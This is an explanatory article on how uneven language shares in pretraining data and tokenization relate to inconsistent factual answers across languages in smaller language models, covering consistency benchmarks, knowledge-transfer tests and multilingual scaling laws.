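# Uneven language coverage in pretraining data and inconsistent answers in smaller language models

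## Language shares in training data and how a model learns from them

Multilingual language models, which read and write text in many languages, learn from very large collections of text dominated by English and a few other languages. The same model may give different answers to the same question in different languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. When asked in Chinese "What is the capital of Canada?", the model answered "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa". The paper sets out to explain why models answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language.

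Models sometimes answer more accurately in a language other than English. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found that several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but failed when asked in English, Hindi and Swahili. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions in different languages, whether or not the answers are correct.

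Models newer than Llama 2 have the same problem. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) measured how well models' answers in 16 other languages agreed with their English answers on a test of simple facts. The scores ran from about 32 to 49 out of 100 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and from 30 to 47 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also found unstable answers across languages in four larger models, each with at least 12 billion parameters.

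The most obvious possible cause of the inconsistent answers is language imbalance, a large difference between languages in the amount of text that a model learns from. Understanding why it might matter requires a rough idea of how a model learns.

### How a model learns from text

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 7B has about seven billion parameters, so it is one of the smaller models, which have up to about 10 billion.

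A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This happens for billions or trillions of tokens. In post-training, which follows, developers use examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model answers.

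The trained model also writes an answer one token at a time, and it can go wrong partway through. Wang and colleagues report that BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, placed Antarctica's Vinson Massif in South America when asked in Chinese. The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token, so the answer's first token was correct.

Imbalance enters through the quantity that pretraining reduces. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and training lowers the average over all tokens. Grouped by language, that average is

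total error = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + sₙLₙ

where s is a language's share of the tokens and L is the average error on text in that language. A language with two thirds of the tokens therefore has two thirds of the weight, and one with a ten-thousandth of the tokens has almost none. But all the languages share one set of parameters, so a change that improves the prediction of English may also improve the prediction of Irish. This is cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of knowledge or skill learned from text in another. How much a small share hurts depends on how much transfer makes up for it.

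### What the corpora contain

Most open training corpora go back to Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. The datasets that Common Crawl lists as derived from its archive include Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, set page shares from the March 2026 crawl beside numbers of speakers for 30 languages, among them these:

| Language | Share of pages (%) | First- and second-language speakers (millions) |
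|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1,500+ |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | 13 |
| Fijian | 0.0001 | 0.35 |

Russian is not among the 30. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it makes up 6.5% of pages, second to English. The proportions hardly change from one crawl to the next. In *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) give 40.58% for English and again 0.65% for Arabic in July 2026. The October crawl has 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. At the March shares, nearly 890 million of those would be in English and about two thousand in Fijian.

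The number of speakers explains little of the difference in language shares. Icelandic has around 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the Philippine internet running largely on English. Despite its 80 million speakers, Tagalog is therefore a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text is available for training. Some of the smallest figures are probably too low, because language-identification software tends to miss text in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

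Common Crawl is also not a faithful sample of the web. *www state of multilingualism*, from the online language observatory OBDILCI, estimates that English accounts for 20% of web pages and Chinese for 19%. If that is roughly right, a good part of the imbalance comes from what the crawler collects. In December 2024, Common Crawl started a project to address what it called the "overrepresentation of English-language content".

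Developers then filter the crawl and add other material, so a model's corpus can look quite different. *MrBERT* (2026) gives the fullest recent breakdown, though its model is an encoder, which turns text into numerical representations for other programs to use and does not write answers. Of its 6.11 trillion pretraining tokens, 4.12 trillion (about 67%) are English. Spanish follows with 8.6%, then German and French with just under 3% each. Irish has 638 million tokens, about one for every 6,500 in English. Hungarian has many more tokens (122 billion) than Italian (73 billion), even though Italian has more speakers.

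Among models that generate text, the Ling family has a published figure for its share of multilingual data, though its models are much larger than the smaller models covered here. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ling's trillion-parameter version, puts multilingual data at 4% of the pretraining corpus. That 4% covers about 30 languages, and half of it is in Romance languages. OLMo 2, which includes versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, has an open corpus that is mainly English. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the 7B version as their English-dominant test model in *PolyFact*.

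Public information about language shares is limited for other model families. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpora of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as highly multilingual but gives no shares. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MULTIQ* (Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) notes that Alibaba advertised an earlier Qwen model with "multilingual support" without specifying the languages. According to *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-3.5's training data.

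This is one reason so much research still relies on Llama 2 and BLOOM, two older models with known language shares. Llama 2's corpus was 89.7% English and 8.4% text of unidentified language, with 26 other languages sharing the remaining 1.9%. BLOOM's was 31.3% English. For models without published shares, researchers use Common Crawl as a stand-in, as Burkert and colleagues do.

### Four kinds of unevenness

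"Less data" can mean several things, and they need not go together.

The simplest measure of a language's share is its number of tokens. Page counts are a poor substitute because pages differ in length. In a corpus of German academic websites, *RefinedGAW* (2026) found that texts labelled as Latin made up 0.3% of the web pages but 4.3% of their tokens, because a few of the Latin pages were very long. *TokEval* (2026) found the same effect when it drew whole documents to build a training mix of 30 languages besides English. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual text by bytes, compared with 32.9% in the source corpus. The mix contained 266 times as much Russian text as Tamil text.

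A language's share of the training data can change even when its token count stays the same. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tests the effect of this by holding Arabic at about 3.3 billion tokens while raising English from 22 billion to 134 billion, which lowers Arabic's share of the corpus from 3.0% to 1.5%. The added English should harm the model's Arabic if languages compete for a limited number of parameters, but not if scarcity of data is the only problem.

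The quality and subject range of training text also vary, even in languages with plenty of it. One Persian corpus has 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections, while clinical notes, contracts and private conversation remain sparse. In some languages, a single kind of publisher supplies much of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 6.8% of the Khmer in FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion of FineWeb, to state media outlets. Quality also affects how much of a language developers are willing to include. Ling's developers found that lower-quality text, especially in Arabic or Japanese, could considerably lower the model's results in English and Chinese.

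Much of the web's text about a place may not be in that place's languages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted web documents by language and region, and found that a region's main languages other than English supply at most 5% of the text for the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, but most of the text for Central America and Central Asia. When the analysis moved from a sample of the English corpus to the full release, English text for the thinly covered regions grew about fiftyfold and closed the gaps in regional coverage, while the amount of text in those regions' other main languages stayed the same. Training on the larger corpus would therefore expose a model to many more facts about Oceania, nearly all of them in English.

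The opposite also happens, as with Rashed Al Shashai. Aggarwal and colleagues asked questions in 13 languages about people, cities, landmarks and festivals of 13 countries. Llama 3 8B answered 4.6% of questions wrong when they were in the language associated with the country, such as Nepali for Nepal, and 25.8% when they were in the other languages. This gap would be expected if local facts appear mostly in the local language, but the study tested only the model's answers and did not examine the corpus.

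### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from text, so language imbalance affects it before the model's training begins. The Llama 1 and 2 tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, most of the joined pairs come from English text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

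If a character is missing from the vocabulary, the Llama tokenizers split it into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each byte becomes one token. An English letter takes one byte, while a Tamil character takes three. The Tamil word for "Tamil", தமிழ், consists of five encoded characters, so a tokenizer with none of them in its vocabulary would split the word into 15 tokens.

A bigger vocabulary leaves room for more languages. Llama 2's vocabulary had 32,000 entries. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, used 250,000 for a model of 30 languages. They built the vocabulary from 10 million sentences, sampled so that languages with less text made up more than their natural share. A bigger vocabulary also needs more parameters, which take up a larger share of a small model.

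Splitting words into single bytes or letters makes learning harder, because each piece carries little meaning and the model has to combine the pieces into words first. Holtermann and colleagues asked six chat models 200 simple questions in each of 137 languages. The models tended to be more accurate in languages that their tokenizers split into word parts than in languages split into characters. Holtermann and colleagues are right to treat this as a correlation that needs more study, because the languages a tokenizer splits badly usually also have little training text, which could itself explain the lower accuracy.

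Tokenization also changes how much of a language the model trains on. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used the same selection of documents for every tokenizer. With a tokenizer built from English alone, Tamil's share of the text used in training was 41% below its share of the selected text. Across five tokenizers built from balanced data, the share used in training was still up to 38% above the selected share for Chinese and up to 23% below it for Hungarian. Published token counts can mislead for the same reason, because a billion tokens of a language that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces contain much less text than a billion tokens of English.

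### The claim to test

Together, these facts suggest how uneven training data could cause inconsistent answers. A language with little text has little influence on training, so the model forms poor representations of its words (the patterns of numbers that encode them internally). Names and phrases in that language then connect only loosely with their English counterparts. The model may answer a question differently in Tamil than in English because it fails to recall a fact it learned from English text, or because it learned a separate, less reliable version from the few Tamil pages that mention it.

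Matching answers across languages do not prove that a model transfers knowledge between them, because it may have memorised a famous fact separately in each language. *ECLeKTic* (2025) starts from this observation and tests models on facts that are little known in most languages.

Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. However, a model that translates well may still give inconsistent answers about facts. Languages with little text also tend to use a different script from English and to be handled poorly by tokenizers, so the correlation does not separate the effect of data share from the effects of script and tokenization.

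The later steps are more doubtful. Wang and colleagues found "Ottawa" in Llama 2's middle layers as it processed the Chinese question about Canada, although its final answer was "Toronto". Von Rad and colleagues start from the same idea, that the model often has the knowledge but fails to express it in the language of the question. Scarce text could still be the cause if a model needs a lot of Chinese text to learn to express a retrieved fact in Chinese. But while a model that lacks the fact needs more text, one that has it and fails to express it might need only a modest amount of further training, and a more even corpus might not help at all.

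## Measuring whether a model gives the same factual answer in every language

Most multilingual tests report one accuracy figure per language, which does not reveal whether a model knows the same facts in each. Suppose two models each answer ten questions in English and the same ten in Tamil, and each gets six right in both languages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 6 | 2 |
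| Right only in English | 0 | 4 |
| Right only in Tamil | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong in both | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy in each language | 60% | 60% |
| Same answer in both languages | 60–100% | 20% |

Model A lacks four facts in both English and Tamil. Model B can produce all ten facts in at least one language, but it gives the same answer in both for only two of them. Comparing average accuracy would show no difference between English and Tamil for either model.

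Model A's consistency is a range because its four wrong answers may or may not match, and matching wrong answers count as consistent. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence that the answers are true, and it is not desirable for questions whose answers should differ by culture.

When models answer in their own words, researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 which team Lionel Messi played for. It answered Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish, which was correct at the time, but Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese. To score consistency, they used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. Even the correct answers, translated into 12 languages, scored only 0.849 out of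 1 for agreement with each other. Such a measure may also score two different football clubs as partly in agreement because they are similar in meaning.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Xing and colleagues compared four open models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 had the highest agreement in meaning across languages, at 0.577. But it scored lowest, at 0.243, and Baichuan2 scored highest, at 0.342, on whether a model answered the same questions well in different languages.

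### Inconsistency within one language

Models also change their answers when a question is reworded, so some disagreement between English and Tamil may come from the wording rather than the language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, measured the effect of rewording with mParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements in 46 languages. It has about nine wordings for each type of fact, such as "Albert Einstein was born in …" and "Albert Einstein is originally from …". Consistency is the share of wording pairs for which the model fills in the same answer.

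Two early multilingual models, mBERT (110 million parameters) and XLM-R (560 million), each averaged a consistency score of 0.43 across the languages, so two wordings of the same fact got different answers more often than not. In English, mBERT scored 0.53.

mBERT's consistency score in Japanese was 0.52, almost as high as in English, but only 15% of its Japanese answers were correct. The model was partly repeating the same frequent wrong word however the prompt was phrased. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only pairs in which both answers were correct, the score fell to 0.10 in Japanese and 0.28 in English.

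Small differences in the text also affect the scores. Leaving out the full stop at the end of the statements raised mBERT's consistency in Chinese from 0.46 to 0.51 and lowered it in Japanese from 0.55 to 0.52. Translation errors change the text more, but they explain little of the inconsistency in this case. Native speakers of 11 languages checked half of the machine-translated wordings in their language, and on average judged 16% wrong and amended another 20%. The corrections changed the scores by only one or two points in a couple of languages.

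### RankC: comparing whole rankings

One early measure of consistency between two languages was the percentage of questions a model answers correctly in both, out of those it answers correctly in at least one. This gives 100% for Model A above and 20% for Model B. But the measure leaves out matching wrong answers, and it depends heavily on accuracy, because a model that answers few questions correctly in Tamil can answer at most those few correctly in both Tamil and English.

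Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed RankC, a metric that measures consistency separately from accuracy. For a statement such as "Steve Jobs worked for …", they rank a fixed list of candidate answers, including Apple, Nintendo and the BBC, by the probability the model gives each one, rather than having the model write an answer. They then do the same in a second language and compare the two rankings.

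For a question with N candidates, the score is

consistency = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_N P_N

where P_j is the share of candidates that the two top-j lists have in common. The weight w_j is e^(N−j) divided by the sum of all such terms, so that the weights add up to 1 and each is about 2.7 times the next. The top of the ranking therefore counts most. RankC is the average of this score over all questions.

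Qi and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the original language of the film *The Godfather* and three candidates. The ranking in English is Italian, English, Russian, and the ranking in Spanish is Italian, Russian, English. The first places match, so P₁ is 1. The top two have one candidate in common, so P₂ is 1/2. All three candidates appear in both lists, so P₃ is 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is

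0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88

The score is high even though both top answers are wrong. If the Spanish ranking had started with English, followed by Italian and Russian, its top answer would have been correct, but the score would have been only 0.33.

Qi and colleagues built BMLAMA from two existing collections to compare many pairs of languages fairly. They kept only questions whose text and candidate answers were available in every language. One version has 6,792 questions in 17 languages, and the other has 3,070 in 53. The facts probably matter more to Western readers than to others, a bias that comes from the two source collections.

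Questions have about ten candidate answers on average. If the top answers always match, RankC is at least about 63%, which Qi and colleagues treat as high consistency. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average. The models they tested were closer to the random score. XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large both averaged about 32% across 17 languages, and LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, averaged 28.5%.

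BLOOM came in several sizes, which allowed a comparison of accuracy and consistency as models grow:

| Version of BLOOM | Average accuracy (%) | Average RankC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 21.1 | 23.1 |
| 1.1 billion | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 3 billion | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| 7.1 billion | 27.8 | 26.3 |

In Qi and colleagues' tests, RankC rose with each increase in model size, but by only 3.2 points in all, about half as much as accuracy, while the number of parameters grew almost thirteenfold. Their conclusion that larger models were more accurate but no more consistent is slightly overstated. The models also date from 2022 and were trained on far less text than current ones of the same size.

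RankC varied much more between pairs of languages than between sizes of BLOOM. Pairs with many tokens in common tended to score higher. In BLOOM 3B, across 53 languages, RankC had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.69 with the share of tokens in common, depending on the text used to count them, and 0.40 with how closely the languages are related. The model's answers could differ even between closely related languages. For a statement about where David Cameron worked, it correctly chose London in Russian but chose Moscow in Ukrainian.

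#### Facts edited in English

If two languages draw on the same stored fact, changing it in one should change the answer in the other. Qi and colleagues tried this on BLOOM 3B with ROME, a method that finds where a model stores a fact and changes the parameters there. Working in English, they replaced true facts with false ones, such as "Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft". They then measured the model's preference between the old and the new answer in English and four other languages:

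| Language | RankC with English (%) | Preference for Microsoft over Apple before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 52 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 49 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Hungarian | 26 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Greek | 24 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

After each of the other five edits, the Spanish and Vietnamese answers again changed to the false one along with the English answer, while the Hungarian and Greek answers stayed true. The names in the statements were the same tokens in all five languages, so shared spelling does not explain the difference.

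This is suggestive, but it rests on only six edits in one model. BLOOM's developers also did not include Hungarian or Greek among its training languages, so the comparison is between languages chosen for training and languages that barely appeared in the data. The table also shows only how likely the two answers are relative to each other. The raw scores show that the edit made even Microsoft less likely in English, from 0.022 to 0.006, while Apple fell from 0.41 to 0.001. The edit mostly weakened the old fact, and that weakening is what carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese.

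### ECLeKTic: facts in only one language's Wikipedia

A model that answers consistently on BMLAMA may have memorised each fact separately in every language. *ECLeKTic* therefore uses facts that probably appear in only one language in the model's training data, such as the fact that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

The researchers sampled 100 articles from the July 2023 version of Wikipedia in each of 12 languages. Each article had no equivalent in the other 11 languages, contained at least 200 characters and had at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini then wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article.

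Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and rewrote those that would be unclear to people elsewhere. For example, they changed "Survivor" in a Hebrew question to "the Israeli adaption of Survivor". Machine translation produced versions in the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators checked them, using English as an intermediate language for pairs such as Hebrew and Korean. The finished test has 384 facts, with between 16 (German) and 64 (Hindi) from each language.

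The language of the original article is the source language, and the other 11 are target languages. *ECLeKTic* defines two scores:

overall success = answers right in both source and target ÷ all answers

transfer score = answers right in both source and target ÷ answers right in the source

In the example at the start of this section, with English as the source, Model A would have a transfer score of 100% and Model B 33%. A model that knows almost nothing can also score 100% if it gives its few correct answers in every language. The transfer score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy in the source language, which equals overall success divided by the transfer score.

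The table does this for the 2025 results and adds newer ones from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models. The two sets are not directly comparable because the prompts and the models that judged the answers differ.

| Model | Year of test | Right in source language (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2025 | 9 | 17.2 |
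| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2025 | 12 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 2025 | 18 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2025 | 22 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2025 | 64 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2026 | 5 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2026 | 12 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2026 | 14 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 16 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 56 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 69 | 78.0 |

Most of the smaller models' failures are on questions they also get wrong in the language of the article, before any transfer between languages. Gemma 2 9B answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly in that language, and its overall success was 8.7%. Newer small models have not clearly improved. Gemma 4 E4B's transfer score is about the same as Gemma 3 4B's in the same test.

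The transfer score also tends to rise with accuracy in the source language, partly for an arithmetical reason. If a model answers each question correctly half the time in every language, it performs equally well in all of them. Yet after a correct answer in the source language, it answers correctly in the target language only half the time, so its transfer score is 50%. Bajpai and colleagues propose a score that adjusts for how hard each question is in its source language. Without an adjustment of this kind, the table exaggerates how much worse smaller models are at transfer itself.

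Transfer between two languages seems to depend a good deal on their writing systems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet. The perfect score is based on at most 16 facts. Transfer also depends on direction: facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from articles in other languages transferred into Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

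#### How far the questions can be trusted

A bad translation could make a model answer incorrectly even if it has learned the fact. For this reason, Bajpai and colleagues used a corrected version of a mathematics test. *ECLeKTic* checked for this problem by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the original passage in the source language along with the translated question, which raised its overall success from 34.5% to 94.3%. The translations were therefore clear enough for that model, although smaller models may have more trouble with them.

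Hints helped less. Telling the model to use what it knew in other languages left the overall success rate almost unchanged, at 35.3%. Naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. The model evidently contained some of the facts it failed to give when asked without hints.

The weaker assumption in *ECLeKTic* is that a topic with no Wikipedia article in a language is also absent from the training text in that language. Google Research acknowledged in its announcement that models may learn about these topics from other sources, but it used Wikipedia because nobody can examine every model's training data. A topic without a French article may still appear in French newspapers or forums, and editors may have added articles since July 2023.

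Some answers are also easy to guess. One German question asks which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was in. A model that has never read about the station can still answer correctly in Korean if it knows that Bremerhaven is a German city.

The newer scores suggest that many correct answers to translated questions are not transferred from the source language. Gemma 3 4B answered 9.6% of the translated questions correctly. Its transfer score and source accuracy together imply that it got the original question right in only a little over half of those cases. In the others, the model did not reliably know the fact in the source language, so its correct answers must have come from guesses, text in other languages or chance variation.

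Another objection is that the facts are too obscure to matter. The researchers made a second set of 964 questions from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias. The models ranked in much the same order, and Gemma 2 9B's transfer score fell to 33.0%. But the models also knew these supposedly popular facts less well in the source language, so it remains unclear whether they transfer famous facts better.

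### LiveCLKTBench: teaching a model new facts

Researchers can teach a model a new fact in one language and then test it in others, which avoids having to guess what the model has already read. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) uses real events that happened after the model's training data ends rather than invented facts, which a model might fail to learn because they conflict with what it already knows.

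Their procedure has these steps:

1. Collect films, music releases and sports matches dated at least six months after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The gap is meant to exclude trailers and other early publicity.
2. Ask the model for a short summary of each one, and discard any about which it gives correct facts.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write multiple-choice questions from a document about the event, such as a match report, and translate both.
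4. Train the model further on the documents in one language only.
5. Ask the questions in that language and in the others.

The two scores are the same as in *ECLeKTic*, with the training language as the source language. If the model is wrong in the training language but right in another, the case counts separately as an inconsistency.

In their first test, Guo and colleagues used 80 events from January to August 2025 and five languages: English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. Four of their six models had also taken the 2025 version of the Wikipedia test:

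| Model | ECLeKTic transfer score (%) | LiveCLKTBench transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 38.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 74.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2 | 56.7 |

The scores are much higher in the second column, partly because the questions are multiple choice. With four options, a model that transferred nothing would still be right about 25% of the time. Some questions are even easier to guess. One asks for the theme of a love song and offers "Love and longing" as an option. This may be partly why music scored highest and sport, where questions ask for things like the final score, scored lowest.

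Guessing does not explain why Qwen 2.5 7B moves from third place to first. Qwen may transfer facts between languages well once it has learned them properly, and have done poorly on the Wikipedia test because it had barely learned those facts. The five languages may also suit it better than the 12 in *ECLeKTic*, which include Hebrew and Hindi. Guo and colleagues found that it was relatively good at transfer into Mandarin, which they attribute to the amount of Chinese in its training data. All the models did worse with Japanese and Mandarin than with the three European languages, and transfer from English to Japanese was often worse than from Japanese to English.

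LiveCLKTBench gives better evidence than Wikipedia coverage that the model's earlier training data did not include the fact in the target language. However, the model learns each fact in an unusual way, through up to five passes over a small set of documents at the end of its training. Facts that appear occasionally among trillions of tokens may transfer differently. All five languages are also well represented on the web, so the results provide little evidence about low-resource languages.

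Translation quality is a smaller concern. Human judges rated the translated questions at least 4.67 out of 5 for accuracy of meaning in the three languages they checked, though the Japanese was less fluent.

### Random variation between answers

When a model writes an answer, it usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. If researchers ask a question once in Hindi and once in Hebrew, a mismatch may come from this randomness and be weak evidence of what the model has learned in either language.

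In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the difference between languages comes from missing knowledge and how much from lower confidence. They reasoned that if a model has no access to a fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should centre on something other than its Hindi answer. If it has the fact but is less sure of it, the Hebrew answers should spread out around the Hindi one. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, a fact from a Hindi article. In Hindi, it gave the correct year, 1992, with high confidence. Its answers in other languages varied widely but averaged close to 1992.

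They then asked each *ECLeKTic* question ten times per language, converted the answers to numbers that represent their meaning, and averaged them. For about 90% of the questions, the averages in the source and target languages were as close to each other as correct answers in different languages are. Combining several answers also raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

This is good evidence that single answers overstate how far a model's knowledge differs between languages, but it comes from large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. A small model that gets nine questions in ten wrong even in the source language often has no confident answer for its answers in other languages to centre on, and its average answers could agree across languages but still be wrong.

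Removing the randomness can also mislead. Gemini always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 when set to choose the most likely token every time, although its answers with randomness on averaged 1991.7. Guo and colleagues used the most-likely-token setting throughout. Asking several times in each language, with randomness on, avoids this problem. It also shows how often the model disagrees with itself within one language, a baseline that disagreement between languages must exceed.

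## How model size affects weaker languages

The smaller models tested on *ECLeKTic* answered few questions correctly in any language, and their transfer scores were also low. One explanation is that a small model has too few parameters for all its languages, so it learns the languages with little text poorly. Another is that a small model stores less knowledge in every language, including English, but transfers about the same fraction of it between languages. Dropping other languages could improve a model's Tamil if the first explanation is right, but would do little if the second is.

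### Why languages compete for parameters

All the languages in a model share a fixed number of parameters. Some of what the parameters encode is useful in many languages, such as how to add two numbers or which country Ottawa is in. Much of the rest is useful in only one language, such as its spelling and irregular verbs. Each new language adds more language-specific information, and training that improves predictions in Finnish may undo a little of what the model had learned about Thai.

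Beyond some number of languages, each additional one makes a model of fixed size worse in the languages it already covers. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) called this the "curse of multilinguality". It tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. As the number of languages grew, performance in low-resource languages improved at first, because the models could apply what they had learned from other languages, and then declined along with performance in the rest. Enlarging a model trained on 30 languages raised its performance to that of one trained on seven.

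Such a decline may come from having less text per language rather than too few parameters, since adding languages without increasing the total amount of text leaves less for each. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* by giving each model a fixed amount of text in one target language and adding text in ten others. They trained over 10,000 very small models, with at most 45 million parameters, and covered 252 target languages. They also kept the tokenizer for each target language the same throughout, which rules out worse tokenization as the cause.

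They expressed the results as the amount of target-language text that a monolingual model of the same size would need to do equally well. For a language with only a million tokens, adding a billion tokens of similar languages had the same effect as adding about 22% more text in that language. For a language with a billion tokens, the same addition had the same effect as removing 63% of that language's text. These models are less than a twentieth of the size of Gemma 3 1B, so the losses are probably much larger than in models people use.

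Results from other experiments vary with the languages and the task:

- *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) found no significant decline in English, French or German as models went from one language to four, with 515 billion training tokens each time. But all four languages are European, and the translated text repeats much the same content in each, which should make sharing unusually easy.
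- *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied the rewriting of non-standard spellings into standard ones. Performance had fallen by about 40% at 12 languages when each language brought its own data, and by 52% when the total amount of data stayed fixed. More data therefore softened the decline but did not prevent it.

The curse may also be avoidable in theory. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model arranges its representations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 200 would take no more extra space than going from 50 to 100. However, the proof covers only how representations relate to each other, and a model also has to store each language's words and grammar.

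### The ATLAS scaling law

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured the curse in models of more practical sizes. Their 774 training runs covered models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on MADLAD-400, a web corpus with over 400 languages. For this measurement, they trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

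L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the error on text in one language, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens in that language, and K the number of languages. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the error due to limited size, and the third is the error due to limited text. A and B are constants, and the exponents have these meanings:

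- α is how quickly the size term shrinks as the model grows.
- β is how quickly the text term shrinks as the model sees more text in the language.
- φ is how quickly the size term grows as developers add languages. A positive value means that languages compete for parameters.
- ψ is the same for the text term. A negative value means that each language needs less text of its own, because the model learns part of it from the others.

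Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8% (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08) and lowers the text term by about 3% (2^−0.04 ≈ 0.97). The curse of multilinguality is mild, and transfer between languages offsets part of it.

The law also gives the growth needed to add languages without raising the error. If K becomes r times as large, the size term stays the same when

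A·(rK)^φ / N′^α = A·K^φ / N^α, so N′ / N = r^(φ/α)

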